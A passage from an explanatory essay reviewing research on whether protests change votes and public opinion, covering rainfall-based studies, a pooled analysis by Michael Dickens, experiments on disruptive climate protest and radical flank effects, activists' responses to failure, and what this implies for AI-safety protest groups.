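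Hungerman and Moorthy also found more carbon monoxide and more birth defects in the places with bad weather. The carbon monoxide result is weak because they tested five pollutants and it was the only one with a clear difference. The birth defects result is statistically very strong, almost five standard errors from zero, and rain on other days did not predict birth defects.

The finding about babies' health is still hard to believe in full. University of Notre Dame's *Study of Earth Day at 50* gives cystic fibrosis as an example of the abnormalities, but cystic fibrosis is inherited, so cleaner air wouldn't prevent it. The effect may come entirely from other conditions. Even so, it requires a rained-off demonstration to have changed local attitudes, those attitudes to have changed local pollution, and the pollution to have harmed babies a decade or more later, while the survey results require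 only the first step.

### The 1960s and Black Lives Matter

The evidence on violent protest comes from Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s. After Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, riots broke out in many American cities, but rain made them less likely. Wasow estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share among white voters in that year's presidential election by 5.56 points, with a standard error of 2.48. The true loss could plausibly have been from under one point to about ten.

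Wasow also found that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats, but this finding came from comparing counties that were alike in, for example, the size of their Black and foreign-born populations, not from differences in rain. Some of the counties with protests may already have been moving towards the Democrats, so the evidence that peaceful protest helped is weaker than the evidence that violence did harm. Researchers also disagree about violence. Larreboure and González cite two studies, one of them on the 1992 Los Angeles riot, in which violence helped protesters advance their goals. Those studies measured different things, and a riot could win local support for a policy while losing a national election.

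Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Using rain during the main weeks of protest, they estimated that when an additional 1 percent of a county's population protested, the Democratic vote share in that November's presidential election rose by 3.3 percentage points (standard error 0.6). This estimate is smaller than the Tea Party figure, partly because they removed any effect that spread from neighbouring counties.

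For their placebo test, they tried nine other fortnights, and in six of them rain appeared to have a statistically significant effect on the vote. A sound method could easily produce one false positive in nine tests, but six is far too many. Rain in the fortnight starting 29 April, almost a month before Floyd's death, had nearly the same apparent effect as rain during the protests.

Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that wet spells persist, so a county with an unusually wet May may also have had an unusually wet June. In that case the May rain would predict votes only because it predicts the June rain, and the protests could still be the cause. They might be right, and researchers could check by including the rain from both periods in the same calculation to see which still predicts the vote. Without such a test, the result is little better evidence than a comparison of places with and without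 protests.

### What happens when someone pools the studies

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, reviewed these five studies to decide whether protests work. He excluded the Black Lives Matter study because of its placebo results, and two others lacked the figures he needed. That left two studies for his main calculation.

For the Tea Party he took the estimate of 18.81, with a standard error of 7.85. For the Women's March he took 9.62 with a standard error of 4.47, which was larger than the paper's headline figure and made a more cautious allowance for similar neighbouring counties. His method gives more weight to more precise studies, and also allows for the possibility that some protests really are more effective than others:

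weight = 1 / (standard error² + spread²)

The spread is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects. Dickens's calculation put it at 1.19, which gives the Tea Party about 25 percent of the weight and the Women's March about 75 percent. The average is then:

0.253 × 18.81 + 0.747 × 9.62 ≈ 11.95

The standard error is 4.00, so if both studies are sound, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

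Dickens calls this unit "vote share per protester", which is easy to misread. The figure means that vote share rises by 11.95 percentage points for every extra 1 percent of the population who protest. In a county of 100,000 people where 35,000 vote, 100 extra protesters would raise the share by about 1.2 points, which is about 420 votes, or roughly four per protester.

The Tea Party figure is the Republican vote share, but the Women's March figure is the vote share of women candidates from any party. Larreboure and González had good reason to choose this measure, because the movement had set out to elect more women. Pinckney (2019), in *Did the Women's March Work?*, instead measured the march's electoral effect by the change in the Democratic share. On that measure, Larreboure and González's own estimate is −0.59 with a standard error of 0.77.

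Dickens also used the pool to estimate the chance that a future protest would backfire. If the effects of protests average 11.95 with a standard deviation of 1.19, a negative effect would be ten standard deviations below the average, which practically never happens. He rightly warned readers not to take the precise numbers seriously.

Two studies can hardly show how much the effects of protests vary. The two estimates are 9.2 points apart, and given their standard errors, chance alone would typically put them about 9.0 points apart. The method attributes only the small excess over chance to real differences between protests. If the Tea Party estimate had been 18.6 instead of 18.81, the estimated spread in effects would have been zero, meaning that all protests are equally effective. If it had been 25, which is well within its margin of error, the estimated spread would have been 8.8.

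Dickens reported his results with the Black Lives Matter study added. Separately, he reported them with two imaginary studies that found no effect, to allow for unpublished disappointing results. The same method also gives a result for the Women's March, measured by the Democratic share.

| Estimates in the pool | Average effect | Standard error | Chance that a protest backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
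| Tea Party and Women's March | 11.95 | 4.00 | Almost zero |
| The same, plus Black Lives Matter | 7.89 | 3.91 | 7% |
| The same two, plus two imaginary studies with no effect | 6.43 | 4.01 | 12% |
| Tea Party, and Women's March measured by the Democratic share | 7.5 | 9.6 | 27% |

The average effect is positive in every pool, but the estimated chance of backfire depends almost entirely on which protests are included. Even an estimate of 27 percent would be of little use for judging protests unlike these, and none of the pools includes a violent protest.

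Dickens was 90 percent confident that protests work, at least in certain contexts. He later added that he was only about 75 percent confident in his pooled results, and that much of the rest of his confidence came from other, weaker evidence. He also disclosed that he had donated in 2024 to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and would prefer to find that protests work. He had not fixed his method in advance, and he published a list of the changes he made. Some weakened his results, such as using the more cautious standard error for the Women's March. Dropping Black Lives Matter strengthened his main result, as the average would have been 7.89 with it included.

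His 90 percent seems reasonable for the modest claim that some large peaceful protests have influenced some votes. The Tea Party study is good evidence for that claim, and the Earth Day study supports it by measuring a different outcome. The Women's March study adds less support than its 75 percent weight implies.

### Whether the results carry over to AI protests

Every protest in Dickens's review was large, spread across the United States, and about an issue Americans already debated. Dickens acknowledged that the results might not hold for smaller protests, other countries or more radical demands. Protests about AI usually differ from those Dickens reviewed in at least two of these ways.

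AI protests are too small for the pooled figure to be useful. The march past AI company offices in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people in a city of roughly nine million, or 0.003 percent of the population. Multiplying by 11.95 gives a change of 0.04 percentage points in vote share, which no survey could detect. There is also no reason to expect the effect to shrink in proportion to turnout. A rally might need several hundred people before anyone notices it, or the first few rallies on a new subject might get far more attention than their size would suggest. *Go Mobilize*, the study of protests against GM crops, reports that AI protests have had outsized media coverage.

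If coverage is how small protests work, the rainfall method would miss most of their effect. It compares one county with another, so it can't detect anything that changes the whole country equally. Suppose that national television shows a protest and viewers everywhere become slightly more sympathetic, or slightly more hostile. Rainy and dry counties would move together, and the estimate would be zero. This also means that the Tea Party study can't rule out a national backlash that cost the Republicans some of the votes they gained locally. (Survey experiments are better at detecting how people react to news of a protest.)

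Rain mostly deters less committed people, so the method measures the effect of casual supporters joining a rally that is happening anyway. AI groups, by contrast, often have to decide whether a few dozen committed people should protest at all.

The results also concern votes, and AI campaigners have no party to vote for. They want companies to stop training certain models or governments to agree on a treaty. The closest evidence is that members of Congress from districts where it stayed dry on the day of the protests cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 that a conservative group scored. Unlike chief executives, those members were about to face the same voters who had protested in their districts.

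Rallies recruit organisers, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to small movements, which need organisers even more than large ones. The Tea Party groups that formed after April 2009 often brought together people who had first met at a rally. Some defenders of PauseAI's protests argue that small protests are the only way to get big ones. A critic replied that the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and the George Floyd protests became huge without such a build-up.

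Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Dickens that the studies would not have changed her approach much, whatever they had found. She sees protests as a way to persuade people and show commitment, and doubts that a few historical examples can settle how well protests work. She is right that she can learn little from these studies about a protest of 30 people outside an AI company. But her argument would let advocates dismiss unfavorable evidence about any tactic, unless she also says what result would make her stop.

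AI groups could produce better evidence. Dickens noted that nobody has run a randomised trial of real protests, and wondered how anyone could assign them at random. A group with 40 willing towns but only enough organisers for 20 could choose 20 by lot, instead of relying on chance differences in weather. It could hold rallies in those towns and count new volunteers and letters to representatives in all 40 over the next six months. The trial would still miss effects that spread through national news, and 40 towns might be too few to reveal a small difference.

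## Measuring what disruptive tactics do to public opinion

Researchers mostly use survey experiments to study how a whole country reacts to news of a blockade, which the rainfall method would miss. They show randomly chosen people a report about a protest, show others a different report or none, and compare the answers. Most recent experiments concern climate protests that used disruptive tactics, meaning actions, lawful or not, that interrupt ordinary business or daily life.

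A disruptive protest can move attention to the issue, liking for the activists, support for moderate groups and support for the policy in different directions. A driver who reads that protesters have closed a motorway may think about climate change for the first time in weeks, dislike the protesters, warm to a quieter group such as Friends of the Earth, and hold the same view of oil drilling as before. A pollster who asks only about the protesters will conclude that the blockade backfired, while one who asks only which problems matter most may conclude that it worked.

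### The activist's dilemma

The best-known experiments are reported in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which tested responses to "extreme" protest actions, meaning those that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. There were six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a psychology website. Three were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting data. The movements included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigns, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme actions, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause.

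The last three experiments suggested that extreme actions reduce support because observers think them immoral, and so feel less emotional connection to the movement and identify with it less. Even people who shared the protesters' politics tended to react this way. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives lost sympathy for anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals lost sympathy for anti-Trump protesters who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally.

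Other research shows that such actions can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions, so Feinberg and colleagues concluded that activists face a dilemma: the actions that win attention also tend to lose popular support. Many activists may not see this dilemma. In an exploratory survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally expected it to increase public support. If that is typical, some groups escalate because they misjudge the public, not because they have decided attention is worth the unpopularity. But PsyPost reports that the researchers also accept that some people protest to express outrage rather than to win anyone over.

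These experiments are hard to apply to a particular protest, partly because "extreme" covers both a traffic jam and a threat of violence. *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, a separate experiment by the same research group with 800 participants, argued that violence makes protesters seem unreasonable and increases support for their opponents. That result doesn't show that a peaceful sit-in has an effect of the same size.

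The other is that the experiments compare extreme protests with milder ones that participants would probably never have heard about. Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), says it is hard to get media coverage even for a large peaceful march. In a hypothetical example, a march raises sympathy for its organisers by 5 percentage points among people who hear about it, but only 2 percent of the public do, so average sympathy rises by 0.1 points. A blockade that lowers sympathy by 5 points and reaches 60 percent of the public lowers the average by 3 points, but 30 times as many people hear about the issue. Besides the effect on each reader, which the experiments can estimate, campaigners need to know how many people a protest will reach.

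### Whether dislike spreads to the policy

A movement can tolerate some unpopularity if people still support its goals. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) describe an experiment that isolates the effect of blocking a road. In June 2023 they gave each of 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of an invented news report about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. In the first version, the protesters stood in a park beside the ministry. In the second, they blocked the street next to it, and in the third, a driver attacked them while they blocked the street. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the protesters' action was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Support for their demands was about the same in all three groups.

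This is a large drop in approval, with no detectable drop in support for the policy. The participants were volunteers, recruited largely through social media, and were more left-wing than Germans in general, so many had probably made up their minds about climate policy. However, Joly and colleagues found much the same pattern among right-leaning voters and regular car users.

Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, reached a similar result with two surveys and two experiments in Germany. Reading about peaceful climate demonstrations increased sympathy and support for the movement compared with a control group. Reading about blockades and symbolic attacks on art reduced both. The drop was mainly among left-leaning people, the movement's natural allies, because right-leaning people had little sympathy to lose. Neither kind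 of protest detectably changed support for the policy.

The same holds for protests that target artworks, which many people find even more objectionable. Mannoni (2026), in *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, studied these protests in an experiment with about 1,000 Italians. She measured behaviour as well as opinions by offering participants a bonus that they could keep or give to an environmental organisation. Participants broadly disapproved of the protests, but reading about them had no meaningful effect on concern for the environment, voting intentions or donations.

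Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, the first with 178 Australian psychology students and the second with 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint, held at either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping centre or department store. In both experiments, they liked the disruptive activists less. But in the British one, which asked more detailed questions, the disruptive protest left people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than the peaceful rally did. The choice of target made no difference, which suggests that the public won't forgive a blockade because it is aimed at a culpable company.

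The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, however, reports that disruptive tactics also reduced support for climate policies, in line with most of the Feinberg experiments. Nylund suggests that support for climate action may be unusually resilient because so many people already regard the problem as urgent. According to the Stanford account, an extreme protest is unlikely to change opinions about a cause people have long debated. A newer cause might therefore lose more policy support from the same tactics.

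An experiment that finds no effect may also have missed a small loss. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) let 1,907 people in the UK earn up to £2 by counting zeros and then donate some of it to a climate charity. They found only weak, indirect links between radical tactics and donations. Even with that many participants, they couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about four percentage points. Most of these experiments could easily miss a real loss of two points.

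Lawful protests don't reliably change minds either. For *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) told people during a German election campaign how many had attended large climate demonstrations. This made the movement seem more effective but didn't change environmental attitudes or voting intentions.

### A trial with 100 real news articles

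Most experiments use one or two reports of protests, often invented, which may not resemble what people usually read. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Kenward and Vandeweerdt gathered every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest from the two years to October 2025. They chose 100 at random, giving more widely read articles a better chance. About 26 adults read each article, 2,573 in all, and another 649 people read none. Many of the articles were about Just Stop Oil, a British group that used blockades and stunts to demand an end to new oil and gas projects.

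The preliminary results give each change with a percent sign, which could mean a percentage of the starting figure or percentage points. If the starting figure is 13 percent, a 13 percent rise brings it to only about 14.7 percent, while a rise of 13 percentage points doubles it to 26 percent.

| Measure | People who read nothing | Reported change | Readers, if the change is a percentage | Readers, if it is in percentage points | Approximate margin of error |
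|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top problem facing the UK | 13% | +13% | 14.7% | 26% | ±3 points |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | +3% | 48.4% | 50% | ±4 points |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5% | 51.3% | 49% | ±4 points |

The margins of error come from the usual formula for comparing two groups of these sizes. Kenward and Vandeweerdt describe all three changes as outside the margin of error, so they must mean percentage points, because changes measured as percentages of the starting figures would all fall within these margins. Even in percentage points, the three-point rise in policy support is too small for a simple comparison of two percentages to detect. They presumably used a more precise analysis, perhaps one based on people's full scores, but the rise in policy support is still the least secure of the three results.

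The doubling in attention is the largest effect and perhaps the least surprising, because people who have just read about an environmental protest are likely to mention the environment when asked to name a national problem. Kenward and Vandeweerdt give more weight to policy support and environmentalist identity because attention fluctuates more. They detected no change in concern about climate change or in willingness to act. The details of the protest or the reporting made little difference.

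The fall in environmentalist identity could be serious, since people who see themselves as environmentalists are more likely to act. However, some readers may only have meant that they weren't like the environmentalists in the article. Kenward and Vandeweerdt lean towards thinking the gain in policy support matters more, so the activism probably helped overall. Of the 12 colleagues they asked, six leaned the same way, one thought the loss of identity mattered more, and five thought it was too uncertain to call. That split seems to reflect the strength of the evidence fairly.

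In a smaller study by Vandeweerdt, people who read about activists blocking a Danish road to oppose new motorways became more likely to support them, which gives campaigners another reason for caution. The study also covered an interrupted snooker match in the UK, and found that reading about such protests made people 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major problem. (It is unclear from the University of Copenhagen's account whether this means percent or percentage points.) The larger trial measured views on general measures, such as phasing out new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, so its results are compatible with the motorway finding. News of a disruptive protest might increase support for climate policy in general but reduce support for the protesters' specific demand. That would matter much more to a group with a single demand than to a movement seeking broad change.

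### The radical flank effect

Dislike of a movement's radical groups can also help its moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way radical groups change support for moderates. The effect is positive if the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

Haines studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). According to Social Change Lab's summary, he concluded that the more radical Black organisations had prompted white donors to give more to moderate ones, such as the NAACP, rather than causing a white backlash. Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's organisation among the radical ones, which shows how much the label depends on which organisations are being compared.

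The donations show real behaviour over 18 years, which survey experiments can't. But donors were not the general public, and the timing doesn't show what caused the giving. Radical groups sometimes adopt harsher tactics because moderates are already winning attention and support. The moderates' income and the radicals' militancy would then rise together, even if the militancy did not increase donations.

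*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 people in total, designed to test cause and effect. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The first group's aim and tactics were each either moderate or radical, depending on the version a participant read. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for everyone.

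In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 after the peaceful version and 5.25 after the radical one. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 73.15 when the radicals damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars, and 69.31 when they did not. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants also said they were more willing to act for the moderate climate group, by a similar margin.

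Radical tactics made the moderate group's tactics seem less radical, and people then identified with the group more. Radical aims did not consistently have this effect. In the climate experiment, demanding an end to all fossil fuels within a year, instead of a 15-year phase-out for cars and heating, didn't change support for the moderates. Radical tactics also didn't reduce support for climate policies.

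In the animal experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favours a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. A newspaper reader may read about them weeks apart and remember only that environmentalists caused trouble. Opponents can encourage this confusion by treating the groups as one.

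### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

Over five days in November 2022, Just Stop Oil repeatedly stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and arranged for the polling company YouGov to survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again just afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

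The survey had no control group of people who hadn't been exposed to the protests, so that rise doesn't measure the protests' effect. Other news that fortnight could also have moved opinion. The COP27 climate summit began the day before the protests and continued after them. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys, by more than support for Friends of the Earth did on the researchers' scales. The researchers attributed the rise in policy support largely to the summit, and accepted that the summit could have increased support for Friends of the Earth as well.

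The study's better evidence comes from comparing individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also had larger increases in support for Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would predict an average rise in support of about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09), but support actually rose by 0.06. Even if the link between awareness and support is entirely causal, greater awareness would explain only about a third of the increase, or a little under one of the 2.6 percentage points.

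It may not have caused even that much. Someone who started paying more attention to the news would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and other environmental groups. Ostarek and colleagues reply that a general rise in interest in climate change should also have increased support for climate policies, but that support did not rise with awareness of Just Stop Oil. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't replace a control group. The survey may also have increased the contrast between the two groups by asking about them side by side.

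The German experiment about a blockade at the transport ministry found no flank effect. A news report on the blockade did not change participants' feelings towards Fridays for Future, the more moderate youth climate movement, or Last Generation, which was known for blocking roads. Participants may have known both groups too well for one report to change their view.

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, analysed 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. When coverage of Last Generation increased over a 30-day period, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, as did comments at left-leaning outlets. Comments at right-leaning outlets became more hostile. None of these patterns held over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are not typical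 of the public, but a moderate group would be unwise to rely on a lasting benefit from a radical one.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found evidence of both positive and negative flank effects, in which a radical group helps or harms the moderates in its movement. Harm seemed more likely when the radical group used violence. Moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, but only if it sees the radicals' actions as staying within moral limits.

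### Comparing people before and after real protests

Researchers can also use large surveys that happen to be under way when people protest. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used 24,535 observations from a year-round German survey to compare people interviewed shortly before and shortly after prominent climate protests between 2016 and 2020. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks after a protest. The estimated increase was 1.0 points for peaceful strikes and 1.6 for confrontational protests, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

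This is good evidence against the idea that confrontation generally makes people care less about climate change. It is weaker evidence about blocking roads, because most of the confrontational protests took place at coal mines, a power station or forests, where they inconvenienced few members of the public. The protests also had more effect when fewer people were already concerned, which is encouraging for campaigners on a newer issue.

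Comparing people before and after a protest shows its effect only if nothing else changed opinion at the same time. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, studied 29 Last Generation protests from 2022, comparing cities that had one with cities that didn't. Support for the Green party and concern about the environment rose one or two days before the protests, although the group rarely announced its blockades. The most likely explanation is that news stories influenced both local opinion and local activists.

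Streyczek found no significant effect of the protests themselves, but only 1,068 of the people surveyed lived in the affected cities. The estimated effect was a rise of 3.2 percentage points in the share who were very worried about the climate, with a standard error of 4.6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 12. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that the protests increased worry or the claim that they reduced it.

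Effects can also change with time. According to a talk summarised by Commons Library, Social Change Lab found that disruptive protests at the Grand National, a British horse race, at first worsened public attitudes towards animals, but that attitudes had improved six months later. A poll taken the week after would have made the protests look like a failure. However, the later result doesn't show that they succeeded, because attitudes might have improved for other reasons.

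### What reading one article cannot show

Kenward and Vandeweerdt report that environmental attitudes in Britain became slightly less green while Just Stop Oil was in the news. Most people read about disruptive groups many times, so if each article permanently raised policy support by three points, ten articles would have raised it by 30. The effects must therefore have faded, shrunk with repetition or been offset by other influences. Annoyance may fade as well. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that experiments with invented groups measure people's first reaction, which may be their most hostile, whereas studies of real groups include people who have grown used to them. This could explain why laboratory studies tend to find more harm than studies of real protests.

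Experiments that measure readers' average reaction are also poor at detecting recruitment. Suppose an article makes 5 percent of a country's 50 million adults think worse of a group but persuades 0.01 percent to join it. The group gains 5,000 activists, which could transform a small organisation. A sample of 2,573 readers would include about 0.26 recruits on average, so the researchers would probably detect only the fall in the group's popularity.

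Young and Thomas-Walters (2024) argue in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong* that whether a tactic disrupts elite decision-makers matters more than how the public reacts to it. The Brightlingsea protesters closed their port to live exports by making the trade too expensive there, and a survey of newspaper readers could not have measured that cost. The argument is weaker for tactics that mostly burden commuters, because a minister can leave the police to deal with a traffic jam.

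Policymakers may also respond by punishing the protesters. In January 2024, after climate activists had repeatedly targeted artworks, Italy introduced fines of €10,000 to €60,000 for damaging or defacing cultural property. Mannoni's participants didn't become less green after reading about such protests, but the activists still faced harsher penalties. On the other hand, Social Change Lab found that mentions of insulation in the UK Parliament rose during and after Insulate Britain's blockades. A survey of attitudes wouldn't detect either result. Most of these experiments also wouldn't reveal an effect on actual votes, which researchers have studied by other means, including variation in the weather.

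### What protest researchers think, and what carries over to AI

Academics who study protest view disruption more favourably than one might expect from the experiments alone. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked 120 of them what makes movements succeed. Among tactical and strategic factors, they rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption most important, above winning media coverage or having ambitious goals. Ninety percent thought nonviolent climate protests aimed at the government were at least somewhat effective.

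Their answers depended heavily on the issue. For issues with high public awareness and high support, such as climate change, 69 percent thought disruptive tactics were effective. For issues with high awareness but low support, such as opposition to vaccination, only 30 percent did. Both figures concern well-known issues, so neither applies directly to an issue few people have heard of. In principle, a little-known cause has more to gain from attention, but a blockade may also be the first thing many people learn about it.

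The psychologist Colin Davis, one of the respondents, explained why popular causes differ from unpopular ones. When the public already favours a movement's demands, the movement may not need to persuade anyone and can concentrate on exposing the gap between public opinion and policy. Another respondent warned that attention can also help opponents mobilise. These judgements are informed, but many of the respondents draw on the same famous movements, so agreement among the 120 experts is much weaker evidence than 120 independent pieces of evidence would be.

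AI-safety campaigners have to take most of this evidence from climate protests. By Davis's argument, disruption could suit them fairly well, since polls show broad support for regulating AI but few people treat it as a priority. Disruption most reliably increases attention, which the campaigners are short of. But they are also short of committed supporters, and in the British trial, reading about disruption made people less likely to identify with the cause. Opinions about AI may also be less settled than opinions about climate change, which would make a loss of policy support more likely.

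A radical flank effect is harder to count on. Social Change Lab suggests it may work best in large movements whose radical and moderate wings are easy to tell apart. PauseAI rejects civil disobedience and Stop AI practises it, but a newspaper reader who has heard of neither could easily take them for the same group. Campaigners could test this cheaply by showing some people real articles about a lawful AI march or an AI blockade and others an unrelated article, then asking everyone about the issue, the protesters, the policy and a named moderate group. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any differences had lasted.

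## What the failure of cheaper efforts shows, and how activists react to it

Activists who turn to harsher tactics often say they tried everything else and nothing worked. This may be a sound conclusion from the evidence, or just how people feel after losing. The feeling is easier to study, and psychologists have run a fair number of experiments on it.

Many researchers who study how activists react to failure use the DIME model. *The volatility of collective action* (Louis, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) named the model after four responses to failure. People may disidentify, which means they stop feeling part of the movement and leave. They may innovate by trying something different. They may also moralise, becoming more certain that the cause is right and urgent, and energise, redoubling their efforts. Innovating could mean blocking a road for someone who has only written letters, or going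 back to letters for a veteran of road blockades.

A model in which people may leave, stay or change tactics is hard to refute. It becomes useful only when someone measures how strong each response is and who shows it.

### What the experiments found

Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Failure leads protest movements to support more radical tactics*, pooled nine experiments with 1,663 people who held a view on abortion, immigration, same-sex marriage or gas extraction. Each participant read a randomly assigned scenario in which they had joined a protest for their side that used either conventional or radical tactics and either succeeded or failed. "Radical" here covers civil disobedience as well as sabotage. Participants rated statements such as "I intend to join protests chaining myself to farming equipment," which Dolan (2022) quotes in *New research sheds light on the divergent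 responses of protesters*.

People who read that their protest had failed were more willing to take radical action than people who read that it had succeeded. They were also unhappier about belonging to the group, but keener to redouble its efforts. Winnifred Louis, a psychologist and activist, told Dolan that the effect on radical intentions was small and that in some contexts failure didn't radicalise people at all. The team couldn't consistently identify why.

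Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, later adapted the results for the four DIME responses to scales from 0 to 100. Their figures imply these differences between people who read of a failure and people who read of a success:

| Response | After a conventional protest | After a radical protest |
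|---|---|---|
| Disidentification | +3.3 | +6.0 |
| Innovation | +3.3 | −3.3 |
| Moralisation | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| Energisation | +10.0 | +3.3 |

These numbers are rough because they were converted from correlations. But they suggest that people respond to a failed conventional protest mainly by trying harder, and that the urge to try something different is much weaker. Failed radical protests seem to drive more people away and make them less inventive.

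The participants only imagined protesting, and they reported intentions, which required no effort or risk. If the failure and success groups differ, failure may have radicalised one or success may have calmed the other, and the comparison can't show which.

Carvacho, González and colleagues (2023), in *When social movements fail or succeed*, gave 368 Chilean students who identified with the country's student movement one of three invented reports, which described the movement as succeeding, failing, or neither. Overall, the report of failure made practically no difference compared with the neutral one. On a scale from 1 to 9, average willingness to take conventional action was 6.05 after either report. Average willingness to take radical action was 3.00 after the report of failure and 2.93 after the neutral one.

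Students who were already taking part in the movement seemed more willing to act after reading about failure, which fits the idea that failure energises committed people. But Carvacho and colleagues tested 16 combinations of this kind, and only one passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, about as many as chance alone would produce. The pattern didn't appear in their second experiment, in which half of the 169 students recorded a slogan for an invented anti-pollution campaign and all of them learned a week later how it had gone. Recording a slogan takes much less commitment than being an activist, though.

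### Reactions to real defeats

Real defeats split people more visibly. In *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement*, Lizzio-Wilson, Thomas and colleagues (2021) surveyed Australians before and after the country's 2017 debate on same-sex marriage. The 420 supporters, who won, became more united. The 419 opponents fell into four groups: some gave up, some lost a little interest, some carried on as before and some looked for new strategies. Those looking for new strategies were generally the readiest both to justify radical action and to take conventional action, so interest in radical tactics doesn't necessarily mean that someone has given up on conventional ones.

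In October 2019 Spain's supreme court sentenced nine Catalan separatist leaders to prison for organising an illegal independence vote. Pretus, Sheikh and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Radicalism After Perceived Injustice*, surveyed 805 Catalans two weeks before the ruling and again within hours of it. Radicalism rose more steeply among separatists, people who had experienced police violence at protests, and people who wouldn't give up independence for any economic benefit. Many separatists took the sentences as final proof that voting was futile. But the court had also punished people they admired, so the study can't separate the effect of failure from anger at the punishment. Its radicalism score also included a question about continuing to support an organisation that sometimes used violence, which measures tolerance of violence more than willingness to act.

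Losing faith in ordinary tactics is only part of what makes people favour harsher ones. In *Predicting aggressive collective action*, Saab and colleagues (2016) surveyed Palestinians during the Second Intifada and British students who opposed higher tuition fees. The more effective people thought aggression was, the more it appealed to them, and the less its appeal depended on whether they thought peaceful action worked. Some people would also consider aggression that seemed unlikely to work if they thought peaceful action was useless. Saab and colleagues call this a "nothing-to-lose strategy".

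*‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’* (2025) reports more recent surveys of people in Germany, Kurds in Turkey and Scots in the United Kingdom. People who believed that confrontation works and is legitimate were consistently more willing to take part in it. These are correlations, and some people may want a confrontation first and persuade themselves afterwards that it will work. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* raises the possibility that people who think a radical tactic is effective use it only once they have given up on ordinary ones. If so, people escalate after a failed petition only if they also believe the harsher tactic will work, and the petition did not test that belief.

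### Repeating failure 10,000 times

Each experiment involved a single failure, but a movement may fail every month for years. Thomas and colleagues therefore built an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated people follow the same rules and influence one another. The simulation began with 1,000 people connected in a network like a social media platform, all protesting by conventional means. Each person had a score from 0 to 100 for each of the four DIME responses.

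At every step of the model, an authority tells everyone whether the protest succeeded or failed. If it failed, each person may reinterpret the failure as a success, for instance by reasoning that the law didn't change but the movement grew. People who identify strongly with the movement do this more easily. A person with the average starting score for disidentification, 25, has a 73 percent chance of doing so in the model's easy setting and no chance in its hard one.

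People who still think the protest failed then hear from their contacts. They change their minds if more than 20 percent of those contacts in the easy setting, or more than 80 percent in the hard one, think it succeeded. This repeats for ten rounds, and people who think the protest succeeded never change their minds.

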